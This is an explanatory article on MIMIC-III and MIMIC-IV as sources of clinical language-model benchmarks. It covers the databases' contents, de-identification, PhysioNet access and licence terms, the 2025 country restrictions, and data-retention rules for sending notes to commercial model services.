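# MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV as sources of benchmarks for clinical language models: access, question-answering datasets and validity

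## What are MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV?

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) are large databases of patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard Medical School teaching hospital in Boston. The publishers de-identified the records by removing or altering names, dates and other details that could identify the real patients they describe. Researchers have long used the data to study treatments and to predict which patients will die in hospital. Many now use it to test language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. They give a model part of a patient's record, ask it questions and mark the answers.

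The databases come from the Laboratory for Computational Physiology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a team of data scientists and practising physicians. The laboratory also runs PhysioNet, the website that hosts the data. PhysioNet opened in 1999 with funding from the US National Institutes of Health and now has more than 250,000 registered users. Merchant, in *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard*, traces the project to 1975, when researchers at MIT and Beth Israel began to digitise recordings of heartbeats. They later copied the tapes one by one and sent them to other groups by post. The first MIMIC covered just over 90 patients, according to *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023). MIMIC-III followed in 2015 with over 40,000.

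### What the databases hold

A hospital's electronic health record (EHR) consists of tables and free-text notes. Each row in the tables records one event, such as a blood test result, a dose of a drug, a move between wards or a diagnosis code for billing. Identification numbers link the rows, with one number for the patient and another for the hospital stay. To find a patient's potassium results from one stay, a researcher looks up the code for potassium in a separate dictionary table, then selects the rows with that code and the right stay number. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports an average of 4,579 bedside observations and 380 laboratory measurements per admission.

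The notes are prose written by clinicians. The discharge summary is the most important note for testing language models. A clinician writes it when a patient leaves hospital, and it covers the whole stay, including the complaint that brought the patient in, the medical history, the examinations, the treatment and the final diagnoses.

The table below compares the two databases. The MIMIC-III counts come from *SchemaSpy Analysis of mimic.mimiciii* (MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology, 2017), an automatically generated inventory of the database. The figures for MIMIC-IV's tables come from *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), and those for its notes come from *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023). PhysioNet distributes the notes as a separate package.

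| | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2001–2012 | 2008–2022 |
| Patients | 46,520 | 364,627 |
| Hospital admissions | 58,976 | 546,028 |
| Intensive care stays | 61,532 | 94,458 |
| Notes | 2,083,180 notes, including nursing and physician notes, discharge summaries, imaging and heart-tracing reports | 331,794 discharge summaries (145,915 patients) and 2,321,355 radiology reports (237,427 patients) |
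| Current version | v1.4 (September 2016) | v3.1 (October 2024); notes v2.2 (January 2023) |

The 2016 paper also gives smaller figures for MIMIC-III, 38,597 adult patients and 49,785 admissions, because these exclude newborns. Its text mentions 53,423 adult "hospital admissions" as well, but its own table shows that this is the number of intensive care stays.

The "intensive care" in the name describes MIMIC-III accurately, but most patients in MIMIC-IV never entered intensive care. MIMIC-IV includes anyone who visited either the emergency department or an intensive care unit, along with their other hospital stays. Of its 364,627 patients, 141,175 went to the emergency department but never stayed in the hospital. Of the 223,452 who did stay, 65,366 (29%) entered intensive care. The notes are selected by the same rule, so they also cover ordinary hospital patients. *Medical Reasoning with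 Large Language Models* (2026), which builds a test from 1,000 MIMIC-IV admissions, still mistakenly describes the source as data "from intensive care patients".

The difference affects how sick the patients in a test are. Johnson and colleagues report that in version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV, 2.1% of all hospital admissions ended in death, compared with 11.6% of intensive care stays. The average hospital stay was 4.5 days for all admissions and 11 days for patients in intensive care. A test that samples MIMIC-IV admissions at random will therefore contain mostly shorter stays and less severe illnesses than one that samples MIMIC-III.

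The two databases also contain different kinds of notes. MIMIC-III has notes that nurses and physicians wrote during the stay, so a researcher can follow a case as the staff did, including ideas that turned out to be wrong. MIMIC-IV has radiology reports and discharge summaries, which look back on the stay. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a project that sorts the contents of these summaries into structured fields, warns that clinicians select what to include with hindsight. They may copy text from earlier visits, and they may leave out distracting findings or diagnoses they considered and dropped.

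The version of MIMIC-IV also matters. PhysioNet (2026) still listed 3.1 as the current version in late November. The laboratory added stays from 2020 to 2022 to the tables in July 2024, but it had last released the notes a year and a half earlier, so questions built on discharge summaries reflect care only up to about 2019. Version 3.0 also accidentally changed the codes of some laboratory tests, and version 3.1 restored them. A program written for version 2.2 could therefore have fetched the wrong test, or none, from version 3.0.

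### How the laboratory removes identities

Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US medical privacy law, a data holder can de-identify records by following a checklist known as Safe Harbor, which requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, addresses and exact dates. The laboratory de-identifies MIMIC-IV roughly as follows.

It first replaces the hospital's record numbers with random ones. Every row about a patient carries the same new number, so the rows can still be linked, but the number has no meaning outside the database. MIMIC-IV uses a new set of numbers, so a patient who appears in both databases has a different number in each.

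Next, the laboratory draws one random offset, in days, for each patient and adds it to all of that patient's dates, which then fall between the years 2100 and 2200. Because all of a patient's dates move by the same amount, the time between events doesn't change, so a drug given four hours after a blood test still appears four hours after it. Dates can't be compared between patients, however. Two people whose records both show an admission in 2130 may have come to the hospital ten years apart.

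Medicine changes over time, though, so researchers need some idea of the real date. MIMIC-IV therefore gives each patient an "anchor year", which is a year on the shifted calendar, and the three-year period in which it really fell. In the MIMIC documentation's example, a patient's anchor year is 2153 and the real period is 2008–2010, so an admission in 2154 took place between 2009 and 2011. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* draws 250 admissions from each of four such periods to test whether models cope with changes in practice.

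Very old patients are rare enough to be recognisable, so MIMIC-IV gives everyone over 89 in the anchor year the same age, 91. MIMIC-III uses a cruder method, which Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2016) explain in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*. They shifted the birth dates of such patients, who now appear to be more than 300 years old. Anyone who computes ages from that database without knowing this will give a model the wrong ages for these patients.

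Notes need different treatment, since a name can turn up anywhere in a sentence. The laboratory runs two programs over the text, one with hand-written rules and one with a neural network that has learned to spot identifiers. If either program flags a word or phrase, three underscores take its place. Suppose a doctor had written this invented line:

> Ms. Alvarez saw Dr. Chen in Quincy on March 3 for palpitations and started apixaban on March 5. She felt well until yesterday.

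A model would see:

> Ms. ___ saw Dr. ___ in ___ on ___ for palpitations and started apixaban on ___. She felt well until yesterday.

The note still shows which drug the patient started and why, but even with medical knowledge, a model can't work out how many days passed between the visit and the first dose. Phrases such as "until yesterday" remain, and *MIMIC-Note-Extract* uses them to recover some of the order of events. A fair question about a MIMIC-IV note must be answerable despite the blanks.

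In MIMIC-III notes, by contrast, dates were shifted by the patient's offset rather than removed, and the placeholders for other details carry tags that show what kind of detail was replaced. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a study of de-identification by language models, used these tags to fill 2,000 discharge summaries with made-up replacements. This could not be done reliably with MIMIC-IV, where names, towns and dates are all replaced with the same underscores. Some researchers also remove the underscores. *CURA* (2026), a study of risk prediction, deleted long runs of them before training its models, so two teams that start from the same note may give their models different text.

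The procedure removes nearly all identifiers. Johnson and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 99.9% for radiology reports, meaning it missed about one identifier in a thousand, and a manual review of discharge summaries found none remaining. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* reports that the programs also removed some clinical content that identified nobody. It is less clear how consistently whole sections were removed. The 2023 paper on MIMIC-IV describes removing "Social History" and "Discharge Instructions" from each summary, but *MIMIC-Note-Extract* lists Discharge Instructions among the sections it processed, so at least some of that text is in the released notes.

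Patients could still be recognized after de-identification. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) notes of its own MIMIC-IV test that an unusual combination of diseases, together with information from other sources, could narrow down who a patient was. This risk is one reason researchers must complete training and sign an agreement before they can download the files.

### Benchmarks, answer keys and judges

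A benchmark is a fixed test that different research groups can use to compare systems. It needs a set of inputs, reference answers and a scoring rule. PhysioNet's founders made one before language models existed. Their collection of heart recordings with expert labels let engineers compare programs for detecting irregular heartbeats. A benchmark for clinical language models works the same way, with a patient record and a question as the input.

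Scoring is simplest with multiple-choice questions. For the invented note above, the question might be which drug the patient started, with apixaban and four other drugs as the options. A short program checks whether the model picked the right letter, and the score is the share of questions it got right, so two groups that mark the same answers will get the same score. But with five options, a model that knows nothing will average 20% by guessing. If a model knows the answer to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/5, so a score of 60% corresponds to knowing only half. The options also give the model help that a real chart does not, because one of them is always the right answer.

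Open-ended questions remove that help. The model writes its answer in its own words, which is closer to what a doctor would want but much harder to mark. "Eliquis" is a correct answer to the question about the drug, since it is a brand name of apixaban, but a program that looks for the word "apixaban" would mark it wrong. The same program would accept "the patient stopped apixaban", which is false.

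Clinicians can sort such cases out, but their time is expensive and a benchmark may produce thousands of answers. Many developers therefore use a second large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, to mark the first one's answers. The judge typically receives the question, the reference answer, the answer to mark and written instructions, and it returns a verdict or a grade. It handles synonyms and paraphrase at little cost, but it may pass a fluent answer that contains a clinical mistake, or reject a good answer because the reference is faulty. The usual safeguard is to have clinicians mark a sample of the same answers and see how often the judge agrees with them.

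Some open-ended tests require evidence as well as an answer. In ArchEHR-QA, a shared task described in PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026), systems respond to realistic questions from patients and tie each response to evidence in excerpts from the notes. This requirement, called evidence grounding, lets the marker check whether the notes support the answer, not just whether it sounds right.

### Why so many tests use MIMIC

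Building such a test requires real notes, which hospitals rarely share with outsiders. Johnson and colleagues write in their description of MIMIC-IV-Note that the cost and complexity of de-identifying text are often the major barrier. Other intensive care databases exist, some with broader coverage than MIMIC. The 2023 paper lists eICU, with 200,859 stays across 208 US hospitals, and collections from Amsterdam, Bern and a children's hospital in China. These databases are strongest in measurements, and the 2023 paper notes that most of them hold a single kind of information and leave out free text. The publishers of eICU removed the narrative parts of its notes to lower the risk of revealing patients' identities.

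The main alternatives for notes are i2b2 and n2c2, smaller collections that experts labelled for research competitions. *Clinical Document Metadata Extraction* (2026), a review of software that labels notes and their sections, found that these collections and MIMIC-III were the most used public sources, while many other studies relied on private hospital data. The sources overlap, since the 2022 n2c2 collection consists of MIMIC-III progress notes with added labels.

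Habit and the difficulty of getting other data also help explain why researchers keep using MIMIC. Participants in a 2024 workshop, whose discussions appear in *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025), knew of about 700,000 public intensive care records, but they complained of fees, complicated licences and data holders who never replied. MIMIC is free, and code for working with it is easy to find. Merchant quotes Vivek Natarajan, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who acknowledges that similar resources now exist but says of PhysioNet and MIMIC that "it's still the standard right now".

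New tests continue to draw on MIMIC. *MTDiag* (2026), which examines diagnosis over several turns of conversation, combines MIMIC-IV's tables and notes with two derived datasets, which other researchers made by extracting from MIMIC or adding to it. One of them contains 2,400 cases of four abdominal diseases. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of how such tests are built, also uses MIMIC-IV. PhysioNet asks the makers of derived datasets to include "Ext" in the name if they use the word MIMIC, which makes some of these datasets easy to recognise. Other names, such as ArchEHR-QA and MTDiag, don't indicate where the patients came from. A model that does well on several of these tests may have been tested on only one hospital's records.

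## Who may use the data, and on what terms?

MIMIC is free, but to get the full databases users must pass an identity check, complete a course in research ethics and sign an agreement. PhysioNet sorts its datasets into three access levels: open, restricted and credentialed. Anyone can download open datasets. Restricted datasets require users to register and sign a data use agreement. Credentialed datasets, which include MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, also require PhysioNet's staff to approve the user.

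### From application to download

The applicant opens an account and fills in a form about themselves and their research. Staff then check that the applicant is a real person with a legitimate interest in the data. PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* page recommends adding an institutional email address or linking a profile from ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent identifier. Staff can use either to confirm where the applicant works. According to MIT's access instructions, students and postdoctoral researchers must name their supervisor as a reference. Other applicants need a reference only if they are hard to find on their organisation's website. PhysioNet may email the reference, and the application can stall until that person replies.

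Applicants also state on the form what the data are for, but little detail is required. Instructions for a machine-learning course at MIT (2025) tell students to describe their research area in at least 20 words, and suggest reaching that length with details such as the course number and title. The review seems to establish who is applying and roughly why, but not to assess the quality of the study.

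Staff review the training separately. The applicant takes "Data or Specimens Only Research", an online research-ethics course from the CITI Program. Under PhysioNet's *CITI Course Instructions*, people from other institutions register as "Massachusetts Institute of Technology Affiliates", which makes the course free. Applicants must then upload the full training report. PhysioNet repeatedly reminds them not to upload the completion certificate instead, which suggests that many do.

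After both approvals, the user signs the data use agreement on the dataset's own page. MIMIC-IV's tables and notes have separate pages. The user can then download the files or, as MIT recommends, work with them on a cloud service. PhysioNet limits the speed of individual downloads, and in October 2026 it reported that growing demand had slowed the site further. Amazon's cloud service offers free downloads of many large datasets, while Google's charges the user. On 7 November 2026, PhysioNet released a command-line tool that shows applicants which steps remain for a given dataset.

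### How long approval takes

Approval typically takes one to two weeks, according to PhysioNet's page for applicants, and nobody can pay or ask for a faster review. That estimate is probably too optimistic now. On 18 June 2026 PhysioNet warned of "significant delays" because of staffing changes in the research group, without saying how long they would last. As of 21 November it had posted no further news about applications, and the page still gave the same estimate.

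PhysioNet stopped taking new applications in mid-December 2020 and reopened on 4 January (PhysioNet, 2020). In 2022 it warned of waits of up to 45 days after a surge in applications (PhysioNet, 2022). Staff typically review about 350 applications a week, according to Lyrasis, a non-profit that supports libraries and research organisations. At that rate, a two-week stoppage would leave about 700 people waiting. A group that plans to evaluate a model on MIMIC should therefore apply early, and every member who will handle the records has to apply.

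### What the licence allows

Version 1.5.0 of the PhysioNet Credentialed Health Data License has nine short clauses. Several of them determine how an evaluation can be run.

The ban on sharing access with anyone else is the clause that most often hinders researchers. A credentialed researcher who has tested a model on discharge summaries can't email them to a colleague who offers to check the answers, even if the two share an office and a grant. The colleague has to apply, sign the agreement and download a separate copy. PhysioNet's page for applicants rules out sharing within teams and classes, so a lecturer can't hand out MIMIC notes to students either. Clinicians hired to mark a model's answers against the notes also need their own access. The ban extends to text sent to outside model services, under conditions that PhysioNet set out in *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and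 Online Services* (2025).

Users may work with the data only for lawful scientific research. This can include research by company employees, and Merchant reports that PhysioNet's users include staff at large technology companies. For example, a credentialed employee of a company that sells software for summarising patient records could run the software on MIMIC notes, count the mistakes and publish the results, but the company could not use the same notes in a sales demonstration. It is less clear whether the licence allows an internal test that serves only to decide whether the product is ready to sell, because the licence does not define scientific research. It would be wise for a company planning such a test to ask PhysioNet first.

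Users must not try to identify any person or institution in the data. If a note describes an unusual accident, a user may not search old newspapers for the victim's name, even out of curiosity or to prove that the de-identification is weak. The hospital that supplied the records is public knowledge, but users may not try to work out the names of nursing homes or other hospitals that the laboratory removed from the notes. Researchers who study de-identification can follow the rule by using invented names, as *Not What the Doctor Ordered* did.

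A related clause requires researchers to take reasonable care not to reveal anyone's identity in a publication. PhysioNet goes further on its page for applicants and bars papers from printing individual MIMIC notes or images without the patient's explicit consent. Researchers can't ask for that consent because they aren't allowed to identify the patients. This matters for evaluation because the most informative part of a paper is often an example of what a model got wrong. PhysioNet suggests using a synthetic example or one from the original MIMIC papers instead. Readers can then see the kind of mistake, but they need access to the database to check a real one.

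De-identification sometimes fails. Anyone who finds information in the data that might identify a person or an institution must promptly email PhysioNet and say exactly where it is, even if they aren't sure that it does. For example, an evaluator must report a telephone number that the software missed in a discharge summary.

Users also agree to put the code behind their publications in a repository open to other researchers. For a benchmark, this would normally include the code that selects the patients, prepares the notes and computes the scores, so another credentialed team can rebuild the test from its own copy of MIMIC. The requirement applies only to published work, so a company that tests a model privately does not have to share its code.

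Either side can end the agreement at any time, but the user's obligations continue. A student who graduates, for instance, may not pass the files on to the next student in the group. The licence also requires users to protect the data and keep their training up to date, but sets no deadline for deleting the files.

### Datasets and models made from MIMIC

A benchmark built from MIMIC contains information about MIMIC's patients. Under guidelines that Johnson and colleagues posted on MIMIC-IV's page in April 2024, developers should treat any dataset or model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and, if they share it, do so on PhysioNet under the same agreement as the source data. The letters "Ext" in a derived dataset's name can stand for "extracted" (a subset of the records) or "extended" (records with added labels). Developers should also list the source as a "parent project" when they submit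 their work, so that users can trace a dataset back to the original records even if its name doesn't identify them.

EHRNoteQA and EHR-DS-QA both consist of questions and answers based on MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, so both require credentialed access. A good set of questions about one patient can cover the diagnoses, operations, drugs and family circumstances, and the answers together retell much of the note, even though a single answer, such as "apixaban" for the drug a patient started, may reveal little. If the dataset includes the notes, posting it on an open website would also break the licence's ban on sharing access.

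The same guidelines apply to models, presumably because a language model can reproduce passages from its training data. A team that trains a model on MIMIC notes may publish its test results but should not post the model for public download. This largely prevents companies from selling models trained on the notes, even if the training began as research.

Restricted access makes published scores harder to check. The paper and its code may be public, but a reader who suspects that a question is ambiguous, or that its reference answer is wrong, can't check the data without completing the full application for access.

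People who only want to see what the data look like can use small open versions. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database Demo* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2019) describes one with 100 patients, which anyone can download under an open database licence. It has the same 26 tables as the full database, so a programmer can use it to check that code runs or to practise turning questions about blood tests into database queries. It is useless for testing how well a model reads notes, because the publishers emptied the notes table. It is also unsuitable for estimating survival rates, because they drew the patients at random from those with a recorded death, though not necessarily in hospital.

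MIMIC-IV has an open demo too. In September 2025 PhysioNet published an open version of the demo converted to a common format for medical events. The rule about using the source's agreement therefore also allows material made from open data to stay open.

### The 2025 country restrictions

Since July 2025, the US Justice Department's Data Security Program has prevented some researchers from getting certain datasets, even if they meet every condition above. The program is meant to keep large collections of Americans' personal data from rival governments. The department's final rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), took effect on 8 April 2025, and full enforcement began three months later.

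A week after that, PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) announced that the site was blocking access to "certain controlled-access datasets" from China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. PhysioNet blocks users whose internet address or institution is in one of these places, as well as "covered persons", a legal category that includes some people elsewhere.

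Columbia University's guide for its researchers, *DOJ Data Security Program*, lists as covered persons foreign organisations based in the listed countries or at least half owned from there, their foreign employees and contractors, and foreigners who live mainly in those countries. The University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Data Security Program* specifically mentions universities. A German engineer in Berlin who works for a company based in China is covered, for example. Citizenship alone doesn't make someone a covered person. According to the University of Rochester, a Chinese doctoral student living in Boston is not covered unless the Justice Department has named that student individually.

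PhysioNet blocks access by internet address, which also shuts out some people the restriction doesn't cover. For example, the student from Boston and an American colleague could both lose access while visiting Shanghai.

#### Is MIMIC affected?

PhysioNet did not name the affected datasets in its notice, and MIMIC-IV's page mentions no country restriction, so there is no public confirmation that either MIMIC database is affected.

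The program probably covers both databases. It applies to health data on more than 10,000 US persons, and Columbia's guide stresses that de-identifying the data makes no difference. Both databases are well above that threshold, and both are controlled-access datasets, the kind PhysioNet described. However, free access may not count as a regulated transaction. *The US AI health data collision* (Sherman, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, describes the regulated "data brokerage" as selling data, licensing access to it or similar commercial deals. PhysioNet licenses MIMIC free of charge, but it presents its restrictions as a legal obligation, so it appears to take the cautious view that free access counts.

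The open demos should be unaffected because they are far below the threshold, and the University of Rochester notes that the rule excludes data in unrestricted public repositories. How the rule applies to small derived datasets is less clear. A question set about 1,000 patients would fall below the threshold on its own, but Sherman explains that the rule adds up transfers over the previous 12 months, and PhysioNet has not announced how it treats such sets. A researcher in one of the listed countries should ask PhysioNet before planning a study that uses MIMIC or datasets derived from it.

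### Are the controls worth their cost?

The patients did not consent to having their records shared, because the ethics board at Beth Israel Deaconess waived that requirement, as is common for research on existing records. The licence gives patients some of the protection that consent would have given them, by limiting who sees the records and for what purpose.

De-identification reduces the risk to these patients but can't remove it. Sherman, who has not assessed MIMIC's own protections, uses MIMIC-IV as an example of American health data available for AI and cautions that "deidentified" usually means only that someone removed particular identifiers. The University of Pittsburgh's *DOJ Regulations Regarding Bulk U.S. Sensitive Data* describes how a person with other records, public or stolen, could match them against a de-identified dataset. MIMIC's shifted dates would not fully prevent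 this, because they preserve the time between a patient's admissions. Someone with leaked insurance records could look for a patient with the same gaps between hospital stays. A signed agreement won't stop someone determined to do this, but it gives researchers a clear rule and makes them answerable for breaking it.

The argument for the country restrictions is national security. The Justice Department, as quoted by the University of Maryland, Baltimore, says the listed governments could use Americans' data for cyberattacks and influence campaigns. The penalties also give PhysioNet reason to be careful. Pepperdine University warns its researchers of civil fines above $360,000, or twice the value of the transaction, and of up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Sherman reports that the team enforcing the program has lost most of its staff, but the government has ten years to bring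 a case.

Critics argue that such barriers prevent some research from being done. Merchant quotes Ziad Obermeyer, a health researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who argues that when data are slow and expensive to get, "the ideas that die first are the high-risk ones". Obermeyer was praising PhysioNet for making access easier, but his argument also counts against long queues. A wait of several weeks can end a student's project that has to fit into one term, though it matters little to a funded laboratory with a three-year project.

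People in the listed countries cannot get access, whatever training or paperwork they complete. PhysioNet has registered users from more than 180 countries, and its notice acknowledged that the changes could disrupt research already under way. Other data providers have imposed similar bans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) closed its own controlled repositories to institutions in the same countries from 4 April 2025, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025). These included a cancer database that scientists in China used heavily, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*. The University of Hong Kong lost access to another American data archive because of the same executive order, according to HKU Libraries' *Suspension of access to ICPSR membership data* (2025). Li, who writes for a Chinese state newspaper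 and is hardly neutral, calls the NIH ban "data protectionism" in *Data Blockades Obstruct Global Scientific Progress* (2025) and argues that it will break up international collaborations.

The ordinary controls seem easy to justify. They address specific risks such as careless copying, and they take an honest applicant some time but no money. The country restrictions are harder to judge. They exclude many people who would have followed the rules, and they can't retrieve copies that users downloaded before July 2025. They make it harder for listed governments to obtain new data directly, but how much protection this gives depends on what those governments already have, which outsiders can't know.

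The restrictions also affect who can check whose benchmark results. If they cover MIMIC, a university in Shanghai can't download the database to test its own model. A credentialed researcher elsewhere could run the test if the university releases the model for download. Access may tighten further. According to the MIT Jameel Clinic's *PhysioNet at 25*, the PhysioNet team wants a more robust oversight process and expects that some openness may have to give way to privacy and security.

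## May the notes be sent to a commercial model?

The notes may be sent to a commercial model only if the service keeps no copy of the text, doesn't train on it and doesn't let its staff read it. PhysioNet would rather researchers ran models on their own computers. Both positions follow from the ban on sharing access, because a company that is sent a discharge summary receives it without having signed the data use agreement.

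### How the rule changed

PhysioNet first addressed the question in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) told researchers not to paste MIMIC data into ChatGPT or send it to a company like OpenAI through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another.

The notice then suggested four alternatives: Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers; Amazon Bedrock; Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI, its cloud platform; and Anthropic's Claude. Azure users also had to fill in a form to opt out of human review. PhysioNet supplied reasons to enter on the form, including that the data use agreement did not allow researchers to let Microsoft process the data for abuse detection. PhysioNet must have edited the notice after posting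 it, because Google did not launch Gemini until December 2023.

The September 2025 notice lists no approved services. PhysioNet says it can't verify what outside companies do with data, and it strongly recommends local models. It requires zero data retention, and it tells anyone who uses a cloud service to verify that the provider also doesn't train on the data or let people review it. Researchers who can't establish this should not use the service. The notice also covers derived datasets, so the questions and answers in EHRNoteQA need the same care as the notes.

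PhysioNet tightened its requirements in 2025. In 2023 it had suggested Claude on the grounds that Anthropic didn't train on prompts by default and its staff didn't routinely review them. The new central requirement concerned storage, which neither reason addresses. PhysioNet had posted no newer notice about language models by 21 November 2026.

### Why default settings can break the agreement

Companies store prompts mainly to catch misuse. Some misuse, such as planning a cyberattack, may be apparent only across many requests, so a provider may keep recent traffic, scan it with software and have an employee read whatever the software flags. If the prompts contain MIMIC notes, this creates a copy outside the researcher's control, and an employee with no right to see the notes may read them. A summary describing an overdose or an assault might be especially likely to be flagged.

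A provider's promise not to train on the data is not enough, because the provider may still store it. OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since March 2023, but it still keeps abuse-monitoring logs. The table below compares OpenAI's terms with those in Anthropic's *API and data retention* and in Microsoft's and Google's documentation.

| Provider | Default or standard practice | How to avoid storage and review | Remaining problems |
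|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Logs may hold prompts and answers for up to 30 days | Apply for zero data retention | The setting doesn't cover batch jobs, uploaded files or OpenAI's evaluation tool |
| Anthropic | Depends on the model; the newest require 30 days' storage | Arrange zero data retention for an eligible model | Batch jobs stay for 29 days, and flagged content for up to two years |
| Microsoft (Azure) | May store flagged prompts for human review | "Managed customers" can apply to stop this | Some features, such as batch processing, store data in the customer's own account |
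| Google | May log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, and staff may read them | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default | Stricter logging applies to some other companies' models, including Claude Fable and GPT Astra |

Even one company's pages on data retention can be hard to reconcile. Anthropic's technical documentation states that conversation content is not retained by default, except for its newest models, while *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the company up to 30 days to delete API inputs and outputs. A researcher should therefore get a zero-retention agreement rather than rely on the default.

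A service's compliance with HIPAA also doesn't settle whether the notes may be sent to it, because HIPAA allows a company to store patient information if the company protects it properly. Anthropic describes its HIPAA arrangement as a set of safeguards, such as encryption and access controls, rather than a promise of immediate deletion. OpenAI similarly allows some healthcare customers to process patient information on services that retain data.

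Even with zero data retention, OpenAI may keep an encrypted, processed form of a prompt on its machines for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests. PhysioNet warns that such caching may make a "zero data retention" service inadequate, but it hasn't specified a limit. A cautious researcher would ask PhysioNet or use a local model.

Data retention is a further difficulty with the strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, among the models whose prompts and answers the company keeps for at least 30 days. The policy also applies on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so switching to one of them doesn't avoid retention. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption for their "own internal business applications", but it is unclear whether a university's benchmark would qualify.

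OpenAI has taken a different approach, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for misuse across many requests while the text stays on computers the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would see only the type and severity of any risk the software found. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, so a setting that was adequate in one study may not be available for the next.

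### A worked example

Suppose a credentialed researcher wants to compare two models on 500 questions about discharge summaries. One is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. The other is proprietary and available only through its owner or a cloud partner. An LLM judge will mark the answers.

The researcher should run the open-weight model on a computer that the university controls. Colleagues without their own access must not be able to open the folder of notes, and the software must not upload prompts to an outside website for logging. The researcher must also check that the model is running locally. Many companies rent out open-weight models through an API, and sending notes to one of them raises the same questions as sending them to OpenAI.

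For the proprietary model, the researcher should check that:

- zero data retention is active for the account and project that will send the notes, and the chosen model is available under it;
- the provider won't train on the text, and no employee can review it;
- the program sends questions one at a time, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's batch services store the jobs;
- no added tool, such as a connection to an outside server, passes the notes to another company;
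- nobody on the team tries out a prompt in an ordinary chat window, which the zero-retention agreement may not cover.

The researcher should also save dated evidence of these settings. On Azure, for example, an account's "ContentLogging" entry is set to "false" when storage for abuse monitoring is off.

A model used as a judge needs the same checks as the model being tested. *EHRNoteQA* (Kweon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to mark open-ended answers and gave it the patient's discharge summaries along with the question, the correct answer and the model's answer. With that design, the notes go to a commercial service even if the model being tested runs locally. For multiple-choice questions, the judge received the answer options but not the notes. The rule still applies to those options because they came from MIMIC.

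Running the LLM judge locally avoids the problem. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tests diagnosis at the time of admission, used an open-weight model to count how many of a system's diagnoses matched the reference list. A second LLM judge gave the same count in 89.7% of 6,975 cases, and a manual review of 100 cases agreed with the first judge in 94%. This suggests that a local judge is good enough for matching disease names, which is easier than marking a paragraph about a patient's treatment.

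### What researchers report about compliance

PhysioNet doesn't monitor what its users send to outside services, so readers mostly have to rely on what researchers disclose. Li and colleagues give a full account, reporting that they ran GPT-5.5 on Azure with human review turned off, used Claude Opus 4.8 under zero data retention and ran the judge locally. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests how well models explain discharge instructions to simulated patients, also reports using OpenAI models under zero data retention and running open models locally.

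Other papers don't fully explain how they protected the notes. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) describes sending MIMIC text to Gemini and GPT models through "HIPAA-compliant deployments" on Vertex AI and Azure. This fits the 2023 suggestions, but the paper's statement on safeguards mentions neither retention nor human review. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) withholds its MIMIC-trained models because such models can reproduce patient text. For commercial models, however, it reports only compliance with OpenAI's and Google's terms of service, which are separate from PhysioNet's. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) contains patient self-reports generated from MIMIC notes "via ChatGPT", and its ethics statement doesn't mention retention settings.

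These omissions do not prove a breach, because a team may have chosen the right settings without describing them. One sentence naming the service, the retention setting and the dates of use would let readers judge for themselves.

### How the rules affect evaluation

The rules affect which models researchers test. Kweon and colleagues tested three GPT models on Azure and 24 open-weight models locally. Li and colleagues, whose paper appeared in July 2026, tested Claude Opus 4.8 but not Claude Fable 5, which had been available since June. Timing alone could explain the omission, but the 30-day storage requirement would have ruled out Fable 5 for most teams anyway. Published MIMIC scores may therefore be a poor guide to the best models on sale.

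A large university may already have an agreement that exempts its data from human review, but a student paying by credit card probably doesn't. Running a model locally instead can be expensive. One model that Li and colleagues tested has 550 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.1 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has.

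Researchers can publish scores freely, since "91% correct" reveals nothing about a patient. Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), test items should stay on PhysioNet. The same caution should apply to a file of model answers, which a team can deposit on PhysioNet for other credentialed users.

Researchers may not always follow the rules. Li and colleagues print a "representative encounter" in their public paper, including text from a brain scan report. If the text comes from a real patient, PhysioNet's ban on printing individual notes seems to apply.

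A public leaderboard is possible in a limited form. A credentialed host could run open-weight models locally on a private copy of the questions and post only the scores. The host could add proprietary models through a service that meets PhysioNet's conditions. But the host couldn't show visitors the questions beside each model's answers, or invite the public to vote on which answer is better.

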